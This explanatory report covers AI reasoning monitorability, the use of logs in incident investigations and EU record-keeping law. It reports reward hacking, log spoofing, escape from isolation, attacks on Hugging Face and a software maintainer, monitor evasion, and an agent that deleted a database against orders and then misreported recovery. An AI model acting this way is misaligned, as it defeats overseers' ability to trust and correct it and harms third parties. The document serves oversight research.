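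Training raised this score by about 35 points out of 100. The best result was on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. There, the reader identified 87 percent of cue-driven answers, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The improvement carried over to cues and question sets not used in training. Asking a model for faithful reasoning, or even describing the test to it, was much less effective.

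Training helped much less with cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking an answer as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect that the models have trouble with negation.

They also trained models on more general changes, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most. The gain was only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, the reader improved even without seeing the reasoning, because the model's answers became easier to predict. On the other two, the reasoning became more useful, but it added only 2.4 and 3 points to the reader's accuracy, up from 1.5 on both. Models trained on cues didn't get better at the general changes. The training seems to teach a model to disclose one kind of influence, which is valuable but far from a general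 ability to explain an answer.

### Observers with and without the reasoning

Someone who oversees an agent usually doesn't need to predict its answer to another question. They need to know whether it cheated, lied or let something improper sway it. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built three kinds of test for this:

- *Intervention tests* change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. The observer has to recognise that the change influenced the model.
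- *Process tests* use mathematics and physics problems that, as far as experts know, have only a few possible solutions. When the model gets the right answer, the observer has to find one of those solutions in its text.
- *Outcome tests* use tasks whose result proves what the model did. If a programming task is impossible and the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have tampered with something, and the observer has to notice.

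According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the full set has 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

The basic score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate (TPR × TNR), which is the square of the score Hase and Potts use. An observer who guesses by tossing a coin gets 0.25. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats on 1 percent of tasks, an observer who never suspects anything is 99 percent accurate but gets a TPR × TNR of zero.

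Intervention tests need an adjustment because some answers would have matched the hint anyway. Suppose a model chooses the hinted option 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent with it. The hint must account for at least 0.60/0.85, or 71 percent, of the matching answers. An observer who flags 71 percent of them gets a detection score of 1, and one who flags half gets 0.50/0.71, or 0.71. Scoring against this lower bound avoids penalizing the observer for not flagging answers that would have matched anyway, but it can't show whether the flagged answers were the ones the hint caused.

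The observer was usually GPT-5 Thinking. In different runs it saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. It did substantially better with only the reasoning than with only the actions at every level of reasoning effort, and it generally did best when it saw everything. So a log without the reasoning is much less useful for judging these properties.

Scores also rose as models wrote more. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's capability and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, mostly when the observer could read the reasoning behind the reply. The replies alone helped less, which is consistent with the poor record of models' self-reports.

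The reasoning was a poor guide on two sets of tasks. In one, models judged moral anecdotes, and the user's involvement or opinion could sway the verdict. In the other, models couldn't complete the task because a tool or some information was missing, and some claimed to have finished anyway. Guan and colleagues point out that a model probably doesn't need written reasoning to tell such a lie, so the necessity argument doesn't apply. All the observers were OpenAI models, which may have been better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

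### Useful evidence and faithful accounts

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI team doesn't require written reasoning to be completely faithful, because it considers that requirement too strict and hard or impossible to measure. For example, a model doing a long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text then leaves out part of the computation, but an observer who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it just as well.

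This is right about omissions that a reader can fill in. Omissions that a reader has no reason to suspect are harder, like the preference behind GPT-5.2's choice to swerve. Whether a text is good enough also depends on what the reader wants to learn. If a model's reasoning contains a plan to fake a test result, an operator can stop the model without knowing what made it form the plan, but an applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her needs the actual cause to be in the text. The OpenAI scores mostly concern what the operator needs, and only the intervention tests come close to what the applicant needs.

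### Newer models

Most of Guan's results are from 2025 and cover models up to GPT-5. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* later found that such early gains do not always occur and depend heavily on the training data, particularly its diversity and whether it includes instruction-following tasks.

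In a test of whether models deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, the observer's score fell late in training because of a measurement error. Guan and colleagues had included every question on which changing the prompt seemed to have an effect. But even when the change has no effect, random variation makes it seem to have one on about half of the questions, and the observer's score drops because there is no influence to find. Guan and colleagues now use 60 percent of the samples to decide whether a question counts and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, the late part of the run has too few valid questions to report, so the fall is not evidence that the model had learned to hide its reasoning.

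The evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the company's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning text looks like. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a model may be able to hide something without usually doing so. For example, Anwar and colleagues report from Google DeepMind's documentation that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to.

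Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The 2025 comparison still shows that written reasoning can be very useful to an observer, but its scores may not apply to current models.

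### What people make of the text

The readers in most of these studies are language models, but Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B working on easy school mathematics problems. To find the real dependencies, they deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again, with no randomness in the choice of tokens. They counted the next sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning clearly changed.

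Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and asked which one of four earlier sentences it depended on. It also showed how the target would begin if the correct sentence were missing. On average, people chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. Spending longer on a question made no measurable difference, nor did a scientific background or experience with AI.

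Agreement among participants was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right only 40 percent of the time (the abstract gives 42 percent). A team that reads a transcript together and agrees on what led to what could easily be wrong.

Levy and colleagues call this a profound disconnect between how people read such texts and how models use them. The questions suggest a narrower conclusion. In one, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option is the model's restatement of the problem, which includes the distance. Deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the distance is also in the prompt, though a sensible reader might pick it. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because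 without that remark the model started on a different sentence about what to work out first.

The remark did affect what the model wrote next, so the label is correct by the study's definition. But the model would surely have used the distance sooner or later, and someone who picked the restatement had understood the arithmetic. The test confuses the information a solution relies on with what prompts the next sentence, and people seem to be poor judges of the latter. They did better on a question where the two coincide. The target sentence was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and most often people correctly chose the sentence where the model wrote that it would calculate 25 percent of 16.

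Accuracy also varied by model, from 37.8 percent for R1's reasoning to 20.9 percent, which is below chance, for Qwen's. Language models also did poorly at picking out important steps, so the difficulty is not specific to people. A reader may still be able to use the whole text to predict an answer or detect cheating, because neither task requires knowing what each sentence did.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

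Penalising a model for what its reasoning contains can make the text less informative. In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed a separate stage of training that does the reverse and rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. The quantity they want to increase is the mutual information between the two:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning and O is the output. H is the uncertainty that remains, as in Jia's conditions for faithful reasoning, so the mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that the reasoning removes.

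To estimate this, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output for the same prompt, and check how probable each output is after its own reasoning compared with the others. The reward for pair i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ln π(o_i | x, z_i) − ln( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) )]

where π is the probability the model assigns, n is the number of pairs and |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the three others. The average is 0.25, so the bracket comes to ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If all four texts were empty phrases that left the output equally probable, it would be zero.

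A model could also raise this reward by inventing a code in which a harmless phrase stands for a particular output. To discourage this, the training penalises the model when the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. The training also concentrates on the least informative texts, because the average could rise without the worst cases improving.

The method uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy or evade a particular one. Anwar and colleagues tested it on models whose reasoning had become less informative. One of these, a small Qwen model, had learned to write programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, without revealing this in its reasoning. For comparison, they also trained the model simply to write more. The figures are percentages.

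| | Before | Rewarding information | Rewarding length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3 | 26.6 | 64.4 |
| Programs that are correct | 11.2 | 48.6 | 26.5 |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| False alarms | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The share of programs that cheated without being caught fell from about 85 percent before training to about 17 percent afterwards. Most of that fall came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, meaning that the model moves to different reasoning and a different output. They distinguish it from revelation, where the model behaves as before but its text becomes more open.

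In a second test, a model playing a customer support agent had learned to deny product defects. Its denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent of the relevant conversations, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5 to 93.1 percent. A third model had learned to keep its reasoning short, and the quality of that reasoning on science questions had dropped slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale of 0 to 4. Training recovered 56 percent of the lost quality and kept 80 percent of the savings in tokens.

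The method also helped a model whose reasoning had not been degraded. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent, even though the reasoning became shorter. The reasoning had no more influence on the response than before, but the model was more consistent. It less often planned to comply with a request and then gave a safe answer, which made its responses easier to predict.

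More information doesn't guarantee a better prediction. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proves that shared information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor also has to extract the information and use it well. It is also unknown whether the gains would persist after further training or with a model that actively tried to evade monitoring.

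Reasoning is rewarded for giving information about the output, which may not include what caused the output. As with Jia's conditions, reasoning can score well without mentioning a cue that shaped the output.

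## Records and incident reports from deployed systems

The readers in those studies had the text of a run and a question with a known answer. People who investigate a real incident have only the records the operator happened to keep, and often nobody knows the answer.

### What a log contains

An agent's log usually lists the prompts, messages, tool calls and results in order, along with timestamps, the model's name and the token count. This is often enough to find out what the agent did. For example, if the log contains a command to delete a folder and a reply confirming the deletion, a reader can tell that the agent deleted the folder without examining the model's activations.

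A log is much less helpful for finding out why a model did something than for finding out what it did. Operators discard the activations, and they seldom keep the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written but didn't. Without those, the log looks the same whether the model was almost certain to delete a folder or had a one-in-fifty chance of doing so. The log also usually omits the exact state of the software, since a provider can change its hardware or code without changing the model's name.

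The raw reasoning is often missing as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give most customers of their reasoning models a summary instead. When OpenAI began withholding the raw text in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, a different model writes the summary. The customer also receives the full reasoning, but in an encrypted form that the customer can't read, even when it is saved in the customer's own logs. The customer's software sends the encrypted text back so that the model can continue from it.

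A summary makes omissions harder to interpret. Suppose a professor's hint appears once in a model's 2,000 words of reasoning, and the 100-word summary leaves it out. The customer can't tell whether the hint was missing from the reasoning or the summariser cut it.

Outsiders sometimes get a model's raw reasoning by special arrangement. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version that showed this reasoning. In return for this and other sensitive information, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal team approve what it published.

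### Why a run may not replay

An investigator with incomplete records could run the model again on the same prompt. At any temperature above zero, random sampling will soon make the new output differ from the original, unless the operator recorded the random numbers. In practice, the text also varies at temperature zero, even though the model then always takes the top-scoring token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why. Computers store the numbers in a network with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

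A model's answer depends slightly on how busy the server was, which a user's log doesn't record. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and this can slightly change the result. A common explanation is instead that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the forward pass normally avoids operations that depend on which processor finishes first, and it gives identical numbers whenever the server handles an identical set of requests.

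Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Once two texts differ by a word, everything after that word can differ too.

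The remedy is to rewrite the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of the additions no longer depends on batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slows processing somewhat, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running models, adopted the same approach.

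An investigator can recompute a model's activations from its weights and the recorded text, without having to reproduce the run. But the record has to include the raw reasoning, so mostly only the developer can do this.

Variation between runs matters more when the investigator wants to know what influenced the agent. If the original prompt leads to the deletion only some of the time, a single run with an edited prompt proves very little, so the investigator has to run both versions many times and compare the rates. An agent may also have reacted to something that a new run can't restore, such as a web page that has since changed.

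### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything without permission. When he asked what had happened, it replied that it had "panicked" on seeing empty results. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it.

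The record showed that the agent ran a command the instruction forbade, and that the data disappeared. The agent's statement about recovery was also easy to check, and it was wrong.

Nobody could check the statement about panic. The system generated it afterwards, in new forward passes with the transcript as input, and it is what a person might write in an apology. Experiments on self-report give little reason to treat it as evidence of the cause. The same system also made a false statement about recovery with the same confidence, which is a further reason for doubt.

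A more useful explanation is that the agent could change the live database while it was developing the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development and live databases separate. Separating them reduces the risk of another deletion, whatever made the agent run the command.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident a year later left a far better record. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype.

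For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The report draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent.

From these, METR could reconstruct the agents' actions almost hour by hour. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, but that most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

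The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases, which would be harder to detect.

People normally use a log to check a model's claims, but this doesn't work if the model can alter the log. In this incident, the agents were more candid in their written reasoning than in the log. After the test with "SPOOFTEST", for example, the agent wrote that the spoof had worked. The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, and one wrote that its thoughts might not be logged. METR suspects this is because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning, but it isn't sure.

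Reading the agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. For many agents this was impossible because the flaw couldn't be used that way, but within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. Someone who saw only their actions would have seen them break into another company when they already had the right answer. The Decoder, reporting OpenAI's first account, wrote that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

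Nobody could have guessed this reason from OpenAI's test setup, because the belief was false. It would also have been hard to infer from the commands. This is good evidence that written reasoning can explain an action in a real incident, at least when a model has no reason to conceal its goal.

The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about actions. METR had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, but it also labelled 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR had no time to check the labels carefully. It also couldn't test whether the agents would still attack if told that no scorer would read their transcripts, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model after the incident and METR had no access to it. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced this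 behaviour.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed data, reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident were copies of Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. Anthropic faced the same difficulty of using one AI system to explain another when it had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts in a review of its own incidents.

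When the test began on July 7, OpenAI already knew that agents had misused the same internal system in June. Someone could reasonably have predicted that some would try again, but nobody could have predicted the target of the attack. On the morning of July 9, an agent asked the others for Hugging Face credentials, having written in its reasoning why it wanted them. The record therefore contained a warning and a reason nearly two days before the attack spread on the morning of July 11, but they were hard to find among the output of tens of thousands of agents.

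### The UK institute's own incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code.

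AISI discovered the agents' activity because its security team noticed unusual network traffic. Transcripts of the runs existed, but no monitor was reading them at the time. Staff then reviewed the transcripts with the help of automated scans and catalogued what the agents had done. AISI had introduced real-time monitoring by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

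The transcripts explain some of the agent's actions better than others. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from the technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. In the summary, the agent plans to wait a few minutes before posting under a second identity so that the comment will look independent. The second account then vouched for the code. This match between plan and action is strong evidence of the comment's purpose, even if only a summary of the plan is available.

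AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and described the evidence so far as mixed. Even a clear statement in the agent's reasoning that these people were part of the test wouldn't show why it acted, since the belief could have led it to act or could have justified something it would have done anyway. The belief would have been more understandable in the four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, since Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access.

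In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by legitimate means. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards more extreme methods. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. This is only clear from comparing several runs, and ten are too few to measure how much the mistake contributed.

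### Reasoning that is hard to read

METR's report also shows how hard raw reasoning can be to follow. Much of the reasoning it quotes is clipped, as in "Need decide … Team asks test." OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 raw extracts, so the report paraphrases many others. The paraphrases contain a lot of special brackets, which mark the parts whose meaning the investigators weren't sure of.

The agents also had their own vocabulary. They called an agent that had seen its flag too early "poisoned" and a strict scorer "causal". For most of the investigation, METR thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project. On the third visit, it learned that this was an agent's name. In one message, an agent asked for a way to "bind" a "forge", and METR still doesn't know what that means.

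Some of this is ordinary jargon, like a nurse's end-of-shift notes, which are hard for an outsider to read. The PHASEONE mistake disappeared once the investigators had more context. But in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, published reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways that don't match their normal meanings. More context may not help there, because the words seem to have changed function.

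The METR inquiry shows that investigators can learn a good deal from reasoning that is often barely grammatical. They worked out the false belief about the scorer from such text, but it helped that hundreds of agents had written about the same thing. With a single transcript, the choice between two explanations could depend on one obscure sentence.

### Signs that oversight is getting harder

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used interviews with 25 experts to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) set out the evidence for the institute's finding that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

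According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they leave content out without being told to.

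In another test relevant to logs, models tried to get out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. If refusals were equally common in the weakest environment, the model got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

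Action logs are therefore becoming less reliable for catching such behaviour, at least when it takes only a few simple steps. The monitor didn't read the reasoning, so the test can't show how much that would have helped. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### What European law requires

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. European law already requires some record-keeping and explanation of decisions, but legislators wrote most of these rules without AI agents in mind.

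The EU's AI Act has four relevant articles, which mainly concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness:

- Article 12 requires that these systems can automatically record events that help to identify risks and to monitor how the system operates.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
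- Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisations that use the system. They must also monitor it and tell people when they use it to make decisions about them or to help make them.
- Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision.

The first three were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to keep its original date of August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that define such systems, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

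An ordinary log could satisfy Article 12, which requires a record of events and doesn't mention activations or written reasoning. A company could probably comply fully and still be unable to explain why its model rejected an applicant.

Article 86 requires more. A log can show the system's role, for example that the model scored 500 applications and a recruiter read only the 20 with the highest scores. But if a company passes on the model's stated reasons to explain the main elements of the decision, those reasons can mislead even when the text shaped the decision. In the experiment with identical résumés, for example, an applicant told only that she was overqualified would not have learned that her name had made this remark more likely.

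The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

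The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, because they rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. The court also rejected formulas and exhaustive descriptions, so handing over the activations or the whole log wouldn't be enough either. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

Editing the prompt can answer this kind of question. If a language model made the decision, the company can change the applicant's age, run the model many times with each version and compare the rejection rates. That would be much better evidence than the model's own account, though it can still miss factors that nobody thinks to change, or that matter only in combination. The test also requires the same model, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 oblige companies to keep logs, but not to keep the model running. If an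 applicant asks for an explanation five months after her rejection, the log may be complete but the provider may have withdrawn the model, so nobody can test what would have happened if she had been younger.
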